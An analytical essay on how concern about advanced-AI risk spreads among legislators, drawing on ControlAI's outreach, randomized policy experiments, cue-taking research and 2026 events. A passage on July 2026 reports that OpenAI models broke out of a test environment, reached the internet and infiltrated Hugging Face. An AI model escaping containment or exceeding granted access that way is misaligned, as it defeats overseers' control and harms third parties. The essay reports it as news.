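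She estimated that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that an AI company's board would step in if one of its systems became too dangerous.

One in three of those she met agreed to support the campaign publicly, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would back anything worded so strongly. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then states, without attribution, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A parliamentarian can sign that without personally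 predicting extinction, so a signature is a public position on regulation but weaker evidence of what the signer believes about extinction.

García Martínez attributes much of her success to the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which leading scientists and chief executives signed. A campaigner who says in her own name that AI could wipe out humanity is asked how, and has to prove a startling claim without the standing to do it. García Martínez instead gave parliamentarians the statement and its list of signatories, explained who Hinton and Bengio were, and pointed out the heads of the leading AI companies. Parliamentarians sometimes remarked on a name they knew, such as Bill Gates. The conversation could then turn to why these people were worried.

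Few legislators can assess a technical argument about AI in 45 minutes, but they often have to decide whom to trust. The names also gave them something to repeat. García Martínez noticed that parliamentarians who back a campaign must be able to defend it to constituents and colleagues in their own words, which is hard with a complicated argument. When some objected that chief executives exaggerate the dangers to attract investment, she answered that Hinton had left Google to speak out and that some employees had been willing to give up company shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. To show that voters cared, she brought newspaper articles and cited a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

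Her evidence for this method is her own observation. She kept about 80 percent of her pitch the same in each meeting, varied the rest and watched how people reacted. Because parliamentarians are polite, as she points out, she gave more weight to what they did afterwards than to their compliments. But she did not compare opening with the signatures against opening with her own argument in similar groups, so she cannot say how many extra supporters the signatures brought in.

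The campaign's reported success rate has since risen. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a small climate group, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, or roughly 45 a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months. Both writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. The comparison is also loose because some campaigns asked for much weightier commitments than others.

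ControlAI has taken the method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the group says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) put the worldwide total at 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and ControlAI has since reported more than 300 in four countries. These figures measure the group's effort and do not include how many of the Americans and Canadians adopted any position.

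All of these figures come from ControlAI or its allies, who use them in fundraising. Even if accurate, they can't show what the meetings changed, because a legislator who accepts a briefing on extinction, like a senator who takes on an AI fellow, was probably already interested. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who already knew the subject. Press coverage of AI risk was also growing over the same months, so some signatories might have reached the same view without a meeting. The meetings surely produced signatures, since hardly anybody would have signed this particular statement without being asked. Only a comparison with similar legislators who had no meeting could show whether the meetings also changed opinions or later conduct.

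### Experiments that give officials information at random

Several research teams have made that comparison by choosing at random which officials receive information. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in how interested they already are, so a later difference between them suggests that the information had an effect.

One of these experiments dealt with AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator got one of six messages at random. The control message only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, or told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Stories raised engagement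 by about 30 percent over the control message, and expert information did about as well. It made no difference whether a message focused on economic competition or social harm.

"Engagement" meant that a legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. This measures interest, which corresponds to the start of Rogers's five stages. A legislator may click on a story and disagree with it, and a 30 percent rise means few extra people if few clicked to begin with. The messages were also not about extinction. The experiment shows that officials will give some attention to an unfamiliar subject when an outside group writes to them, and that legislators in states without any AI law were especially willing to do so. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more overall, so the places with the least expertise were also harder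 to reach.

The best study showing that information can change what a government does comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with a national confederation of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors. The experiment included 1,818 of the attending mayors, all from towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about trials which had found that sending taxpayers a reminder letter gets more of them to pay. Of the mayors invited, 37.9 percent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers surveyed municipal officials, usually in the finance department, to find out which towns were sending reminders.

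In the control group, 32 percent of towns were sending the tax letters. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. About 334 mayors, or 37.9 percent of those invited, attended, so the session probably changed policy in about 33 towns. The average increase across everyone invited was just under 4 points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked by telling mayors that the letters existed, or by drawing their attention to tax, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

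They ran another experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to see how research changes beliefs. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and many then learned what a trial had found. On average, officials moved their estimates a substantial part of the way towards the trial's result, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Officials were no more willing to accept findings that confirmed their first guess than findings that contradicted it.

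It was unusually easy for the mayors to act on what they learned. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, earlier trials had already measured their benefit, and a mayor can send them without anyone's permission. Someone who becomes worried about advanced AI after a briefing in Westminster has no equivalent step to take and no body of trials to rely on.

A study of the US Congress comes closer to a legislator's situation. In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups for *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. Staff in one group told a policy associate what they needed to know about children and families, then met a team of researchers who worked on those questions. The other offices got only publicly available research materials. After about six months, the offices that had met researchers rated research 7 percent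 more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for deciding policy directly. About 23 percent more of them introduced bills whose text drew on research or called for it, but they were no more likely to introduce bills on children and families.

Crowley and colleagues asked congressional offices what they were already working on and supplied evidence for that. They did not lobby, and they took care not to change the offices' goals. An advocate for AI safety has her own goal, and another set of experiments suggests that legislators notice the difference.

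*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments, one of them in a Southern state's lower house, where 16 bills to help military veterans were pending. The researchers randomly assigned some legislators to hear about four of the bills from a staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus, a group of members interested in the subject. Others heard from a disabled veteran who campaigned on such issues, had once been an intern at the legislature and knew many of its members. Both men used the same research, and each met nearly all of the legislators on his list. The staff member's briefings made legislators about 4 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill (add their names to it as public supporters). The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect.

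In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a Northern state sent legislators material on education funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter. These efforts also failed, and in the last one no legislator in either group posted. Legislators may discount what they hear from someone who clearly wants the bill to pass. But the evidence that the veteran failed rests on one man and 24 assigned legislators. Zelizer, who was the staff member, also told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he had not watched the veteran's meetings and could not be sure what the veteran covered.

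ControlAI's advisers are advocates in the same sense. García Martínez's decision to lead with other people's names seems a sensible way to avoid the discount that Camp and colleagues suspected, because Hinton and Bengio have no campaign to promote to her listeners. The same experiments are a reason to doubt that her briefings changed as many minds as the signatures suggest. They are not conclusive, because the lobbyists were explaining what a bill would do, while she was telling people about a danger most of them had never considered.

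Voters may have more influence than either kind of visitor. Zelizer told Grossmann about experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan in which interest groups got constituents to contact randomly chosen legislators about a bill on smoke-free workplaces or bullying. The contact made those legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives, but its supporters think the results have been modest so far, estimating that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced between five and ten signatures.

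### Cue-taking

Legislators vote on far more subjects than they can study. Political scientists have long suspected that legislators manage this by cue-taking, which means following a trusted colleague who knows the subject better. Donald Matthews and James Stimson described it in 1975 after interviewing members of Congress, and members told the political scientist John Kingdon that they did it more than half the time.

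As with the doctors who took up tetracycline, similar behaviour does not prove influence, and legislators also choose friends who think as they do, which makes influence harder to identify. Zelizer avoided this problem in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* by briefing randomly chosen legislators and then tracking the colleagues who shared their offices. If those colleagues became more likely to support a bill that only the briefed legislator had heard about, the change must have started with the briefing, however alike the two were beforehand.

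He gained access by offering to work as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus in the Southern legislature. In 2015 he met about 75 of the roughly 100 members of the lower house. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and drew four of them at random for each member. He gave each member a page of research and about 15 minutes of discussion. One bill would have exempted student cadets' military classes from the limit on credit hours that a state scholarship would pay for. Those classes used up the hours, so cadets lost the money before they graduated. The bill appealed to supporters of both the armed forces and education, but it failed because it cost money.

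Briefing 20 legislators on a bill produced about one extra cosponsor. Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, the year the campaigning veteran took part, and combined the data from both years to study office mates. The effect on a briefed legislator's office mate was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the briefed legislator. Zelizer had expected some effect on office mates after working in one of the shared offices, where two legislators' assistants talked all day.

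To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose a caucus briefs 100 legislators on one veterans' bill, and each shares an office with a colleague who hears nothing from the caucus. Nearly 10 percent of members in this legislature cosponsored such a bill even without a briefing.

| | Would have cosponsored anyway | Cosponsor because of the briefings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 briefed legislators | 10 | 5 |
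| 100 office mates | 10 | 3 |

A campaigner who counted the names of people he had met would find 15 and report a success rate of 15 percent, three times the true effect of 5 points. He would also miss the three office mates. ControlAI's rate of one in two similarly includes any legislators who would have endorsed its statement unprompted, although the error may well be smaller because so few would have done so.

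Three extra supporters for every five is a useful gain, but too small for support to keep spreading on its own. If each new supporter influenced one further colleague at the same rate, the five would bring in three, the three would bring in 1.8, and so on, until the total levelled off at 12.5 (5 ÷ 0.4). Support would keep growing without more briefings only if each supporter won over more than one other person on average. A legislator with several close colleagues might do that, but Zelizer measured the effect on only one office mate per legislator, and those office mates may have responded to information they overheard rather than to the other legislator's signature.

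In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong looked for the same behaviour in Washington. Nobody there has let a researcher brief randomly chosen members on this scale, so he used committee appointments instead. Members who join a committee attend its hearings and drafting sessions and soon know more about its subject than most colleagues. Nearly all appointments follow an election, when much else in Congress changes too, so Fong studied the 289 between 1979 and 2015 that came mid-session because another member had died, resigned or moved. He then identified each appointee's likely followers, the colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills.

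Before an appointment, such a pair voted the same way about 73.5 percent of the time on bills in the committee's field. Afterwards, their agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points more than in otherwise similar pairs where neither member had joined the committee, or about 3.9 votes per two-year Congress. Fong found no effect when he ran the same test on dates two Congresses before the real appointments, so the pairs' votes were probably not already converging.

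The average member had 45.6 such sources of advice across all committees. At 3.9 votes per source, that comes to about 176 of the 945 votes in a typical Congress. Fong estimates that about 18 percent of voting decisions depend on cues, with a wide range of 5.4 to 31.5 percent. The total depends on the assumption that long-serving committee members influence their colleagues as much as new arrivals do.

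Fong found a larger effect between members of opposite parties (4.5 percentage points) than between members of the same party (1.4 points, not distinguishable from zero). He argues that a colleague in the same party mostly recommends what party leaders already want, so following her seldom changes a vote, while a trusted opponent gives advice that a member would not otherwise hear. If the same holds for AI, a campaign would gain most by persuading a legislator whom members of the other party already listen to.

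### Whether concern about AI spreads this way

Lawmakers probably often take cues from each other when a question is technical, time is short and voters are not paying close attention. AI seems to fit this description, since most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met knew little about it. The US Senate's AI fellows may also have had more influence than their numbers would suggest, if other senators trusted the four leading the AI inquiry and followed their lead.

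Veterans' bills are a poor guide to advanced AI in other respects. Hardly anybody opposes helping veterans, and the main argument against most of the bills was their cost. On advanced AI, legislators hear from people who disagree about whether the danger exists. British ministers had at least 530 meetings with AI companies or their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, by lgonza's count from government records, and at the lead department industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers rather than ministers, but MPs also told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them. Zelizer told Grossmann that he would expect much smaller effects on issues where legislators already face calls from voters and pressure from their parties.

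Party loyalty could also stop lawmakers from taking cues from the other party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They describe early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan and ask what might make it partisan. A lawmaker can follow an opponent's advice on fishing nets without anybody noticing, but once a party has made AI one of its causes, she could lose an endorsement for doing the same on AI.

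Lawmakers' concerns about AI were still mixed at a roundtable that members of a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on 16 April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's official website, describes the discussion. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible limits and pictured the house on fire in ten years. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if people felt the effects of AI before Congress had prepared for them.

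Other members had different concerns. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research.

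Many of the members referred to Anthropic's recent announcement that its Mythos model was so good at breaking into computer systems that only selected customers could use it. Crane and Frost may have influenced each other, but an announcement that reached everyone at once is a simpler explanation for why Republicans and Democrats were alarmed in the same week. In Bass's model, such an announcement is an external influence. The roundtable was also not considering a bill, so members had no vote on which to follow a colleague. Zelizer found that cue-taking happens late in the policymaking process, and few proposals on catastrophic AI risk have reached that stage.

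The British list of signatories is better evidence, because it records a definite act by named people. Some of its features fit cue-taking. García Martínez asked the parliamentarians she met to introduce her to colleagues, so recruitment happened partly through existing friendships. The reported success rate also rose from one in three to nearly one in two as the list grew, perhaps because each new name made the next person less afraid of looking foolish. But the advisers may have improved their pitch, the news may have become more alarming, or the campaign may have calculated the rate differently. The later figure leaves out politicians who already supported the campaign.

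Judging by the campaign's own figures, many signatories seem not to have needed a briefing. If 48.5 percent of about 160 meetings produced a signature, briefings account for about 78 of the 125 names at most. The other 45 to 50 people must have signed by email or before their meeting began. Between five and ten of them signed because constituents emailed them. The rest could have followed colleagues, but they could equally have been responding to letters from ControlAI, which had been writing to parliamentarians generally.

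Signing a statement is also easier than sponsoring legislation. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. They included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives, both of whom had signed ControlAI's statement. Even if all 11 had signed it, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who did. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help and has since introduced a bill against superintelligence that the group wrote, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports.

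ControlAI could test whether its supporters influence one another by approaching legislators in random order, then checking whether the colleagues of those it met first signed sooner than the colleagues of those it had not yet met. It could identify those colleagues by committee membership or past cosponsorship, as Fong did. The group plans to work in every G7 country, so it could try this in several new legislatures. The main drawback is that it could not approach the likeliest supporters first.

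## What warnings, resignations and incidents do to attention

Legislators who have never met can take up a concern in the same week if the same news reaches all of them. In Bass's model, such news is an external influence. For AI, these influences have included a product launch, several open letters, a break-in by AI systems and a resignation. Political scientists have three well-known theories of how such events affect public and official attention.

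### Three theories of attention

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. To qualify, an event must be rare and must do harm or show that greater harm is possible. The public and officials must also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have no head start in deciding how to describe the problem.

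Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents by counting news stories and testimony to Congress. Attention jumped after the worst events, but what followed depended on whether an organised group was ready to use that attention. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed a law in 1990. No organised group pressed for hurricane prevention, and after hurricanes members of Congress talked mostly about relief money.

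John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that an idea has a real chance of becoming law when officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the people in power want to act, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. Advocates often write their proposals years earlier and wait for a problem to attach them to. An event usually supplies only the problem, so on Kingdon's account even great alarm will produce no law if the people in power don't want to act. Windows also close quickly, because the event drops out of the news or officials feel they have done something.

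The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) he described a cycle that begins with a problem only experts know about. An event then alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realise that a solution would cost money or take away things they like, and their interest declines until the issue enters a long period of little attention with occasional revivals. The cycle is most likely when few people suffer from the problem day to day and many benefit from its causes. Advanced AI risk meets both conditions, since the catastrophe has not happened and hundreds of millions of people use the products. Downs still expected agencies founded during the alarm to carry on, and the issue to get more attention on average than it did before.

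### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. The release was sudden, and officials learned of it when everyone else did, but it was not a disaster. The warnings came months later. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. No laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

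On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, explaining that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short text was meant to help them. Granovetter's threshold model, in which people act once enough others have, suggests how a long list of signatures could make speaking up easier.

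Officials responded, but the effect of each letter is hard to isolate. Stanford University's AI Index counted 88 AI-related bills in the US Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, but those figures include every kind of AI bill, and ChatGPT would surely have caused some of the increase without any letter. The Senate hearing at which Sam Altman asked for regulation took place two weeks before the extinction statement. The statement's influence is clearer in September, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

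Kingdon's theory fits the difference between London and Washington. Rishi Sunak was willing to act, and his proposals, a taskforce and a summit, needed no new laws, while Chuck Schumer's Senate inquiry was still collecting ideas. Downs's theory fits what came later. The successor to the Bletchley summit, held in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its name, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain's institute and Yoshua Bengio's international report survived, as Downs would have expected.

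Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, another senior employee, left the company in May 2024, in the middle of this decline. Leike wrote on the social network X that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His post got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public took the departures for a quarrel inside one company.

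### From the Statement on Superintelligence to the Hugging Face break-in

The Future of Life Institute issued another public appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The 2023 statement had asked governments to make the risk a priority without saying how. Signatories of the new statement ranged from Bengio and Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. According to Improve the News' summary, *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban*, opponents replied that progress depends on slow trial and error in the physical world, which would keep any single system from dominating.

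The statement did not follow an alarming event, so in Kingdon's terms it supplied a proposal but did not draw more attention to the problem. Within a year, bills to ban superintelligence had appeared in Britain and the United States. The statement may have helped make the demand for a ban respectable, but ControlAI had been pressing British legislators on the same subject since 2024.

News coverage of AI's dangers rose unevenly in this period. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports that the OECD collects into 14 themes. Some themes took a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A total for "AI risk" can therefore hide a shift from, say, privacy to cyberattacks.

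Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was closer to a focusing event, because the public and officials learned of a possible harm at the same time, when the company decided to restrict the model. Mythos alarmed members at the House roundtable that month, but they also raised worries they already had. According to SecurityWeek, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images made in the likeness of real people. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Mythos seems to have raised attention to AI in general, while speakers differed on what the danger was.

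The July incident fits Birkland's definition best. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic reported a similar scare. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, though industry observers doubted it would have much force. Nationwide protests against data centres also took place in July, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered them in the same issue as the break-in.

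### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

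Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

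By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". On the Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed. On the Monday Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

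These statements followed the post so closely, and so many of them mentioned it, that the post must have caused a good share of them. Proposals to ban superintelligence, however, came before the post. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), which Time published at 16:13 UTC on 8 September, described bills to do so in both the United States and Britain. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and the number of Coxon's post corresponds to 00:04 UTC on 9 September, almost eight hours after the article appeared. The idea was therefore already in circulation before the post, and progressive Democrats in Congress rolled out their own ban on 23 September (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

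Other members also used the attention from the resignation to promote bills they had already written, as Kingdon thought advocates do. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed the leadership for a vote on their own AI bill, the subject of Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

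Members of Congress who wanted to act on AI lacked support from the president and the House leadership. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, warned that emergency regulation would lose the race with China. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Johnson used them for a narrow bill on data centres. Responsibility for AI was scattered across committees, and the members who wanted to act disagreed about whether to ban, pause, test or merely report.

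Some support for action also came from people who did not believe in the danger. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine the people who make them. The lawmaker still backed a special committee on AI, because its staff would study the subject so that others would not have to.

The resignation is an odd focusing event because it was only a statement. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classed it as a hazard rather than an incident, since no harm had occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim, yet by most accounts the resignation made the subject unavoidable in Washington. Birkland's theory would suggest the reverse. The resignation may have had more effect because the break-in needed explaining, while anyone could understand a man quitting his job because he thought the product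 might kill everyone.

### Why this warning travelled further

Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years. Three of them posted on X, which allows a rough comparison using figures from Lichtenberg and Axios.

| Resignation | Views on X | Public opposition to data centres | Time to next US national election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Barely an issue | Under 6 months |
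| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Becoming a majority view | 9 months |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 115 million by the next day | Clear majority | 8 weeks |

X can count the same person more than once, so 115 million views represent fewer than 115 million people. The gap is still far too large for a difference in counting to explain.

More capable AI systems may explain why the September warning had more effect than earlier ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the ground had dried by September because of the Hugging Face break-in and results such as OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, a famous problem about how fluids flow. His account is useful partly because he thinks the chance of complete extinction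 is too low to be worth discussing, so he has no reason to favour the warning. It also fits the timing, since Mythos, the break-in and the mathematics all came after Sharma's post. But the employees' letter in July came from people who knew the same systems, and it had far less effect.

The messenger's standing alone does not explain why Coxon's warning drew more attention than those of 2023. Hinton is a Nobel laureate, and the chief executives of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement, while Coxon was unknown to the public and had been at Anthropic for four months. This time, however, senior staff at the company he accused confirmed the warning while still working there. That probably helped keep the story alive, because reporters who asked whether Coxon was exaggerating got the answer from his former colleagues.

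**The election campaign.** Leike resigned less than six months before a presidential election without setting off anything similar, so a coming election is not enough to explain the reaction. But in 2026 candidates had a popular grievance to connect with AI. Lichtenberg cites three trackers that dated the turn in opinion against data centres to February and March 2026. He also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. People who object to a data centre are mostly worried about their electricity bills and need not believe anything about extinction. Still, their anger let politicians attack AI companies with little risk of offending voters. This explains the candidates' behaviour better than it explains the views, most of which came before the politicians spoke.

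Members of Congress were able to comment quickly because draft bills already existed, but those bills don't explain the public attention, since hardly anyone shares a post because of a bill.

Commentators usually underestimate how much chance affects which warnings get attention. Lichtenberg mentions the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a belief more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

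An experiment by the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, published in 2006, shows how unpredictable such a process can be. About 14,000 people chose among 48 unknown songs. The researchers put some of them in eight separate groups, where they could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The download counts started at zero in every group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others, so a song could be a hit in one group and fail in another.

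Coxon had some luck and some help. He arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the post, which he calls normal practice. He doubts that anyone involved expected what followed.

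Only one of a handful of warnings was a great success, so no analysis can determine how much each cause contributed. Most likely, stronger AI systems and hostility to the industry made it much easier for a warning to catch on in 2026, and luck played a large part in which one did. Congress could then respond faster because bills had already been drafted.

### Whether attention lasted

The subject stayed in the news through the autumn. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran headlines on a dialogue on AI between the United States and China by 29 September and on an accord between six AI companies and the White House by 13 October. By late November its headlines were about the midterm elections, lawsuits over loss of control and fears of cyberattacks. In early December Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator behind the proposed ban, called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech,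 Newsweek reported.

Headlines from an AI safety newsletter are a poor measure of attention, because the newsletter covers the subject whether or not the public is interested. They are still a record of events, and they show that officials kept acting after the first week. Even the White House, which had dismissed the alarm in September, was signing an agreement with companies a month later. The voluntary review in August shows that it had begun moving in this direction before the resignation.

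Three months is also too short to tell whether the cycle Downs described has run its course. Suppose the share of people who call AI one of the country's most important problems rises from 4 percent before an event to 28 percent at the peak, then each month loses a quarter of its remaining distance to the level where it will settle. After three months, the share would be about 16 percent if it is going to settle at 8 percent, double its old level, and about 14 percent if it is going to return to 4.

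| | Before | Peak | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at a higher level | 4 | 28 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Returns to the old level | 4 | 28 | 14.1 | 4.8 |

After three months the two versions differ by 2.3 points, about the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. After a year both percentages are much lower and the difference is nearly 4 points, which a poll could detect. The figures are invented, but with any gradual fade the two versions are hard to tell apart early on. An observer in December 2026 would see a decline in both cases and could easily conclude that the episode was over.

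Kingdon's theory puts more weight on scheduled events such as elections, which open policy windows. In September many Democrats described AI as something to tackle in 2027 if they won a majority. In November they won both houses, and they will control the committees from January. Trump can still veto what they pass. By early December Congress had enacted none of the proposals to ban or pause superintelligence.

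### The objection that the warnings are marketing

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the autumn's warnings also promoted AI, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Critics cited in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) say Anthropic and OpenAI want to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Prior (2026) reported in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* that some Republican lawmakers had similar suspicions about the industry's motives. The timing helped the critics' case, because both companies were preparing to go public.

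The objection is weakest against Coxon. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, giving up a stake that a higher valuation would have made more valuable. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but his post also accused OpenAI and urged researchers at the laboratories to consider whether to keep working there. A company seeking investors gains little when its staff quit, or when its head of alignment science says publicly that it has no concrete plan for controlling what it is building.

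The motives of chief executives are easier to doubt. Amodei gave up nothing on the day he called for everyone to slow down, and Axios observed that the companies were going "full speed ahead" while asking for regulation. A better test of sincerity is whether they act against their own interests, by delaying a model without waiting for rivals or by supporting a binding rule when a legislature is about to vote on it. The industry's large campaign funds against AI laws suggest that much of it would fail that test.

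SiliconANGLE reported that the investor Azeem Azhar had proposed another test: if Anthropic is honest, the risk should appear in the prospectus it has to file before selling shares. Its inclusion would prove less than Azhar hoped, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, knowing that shareholders can sue over any they leave out.

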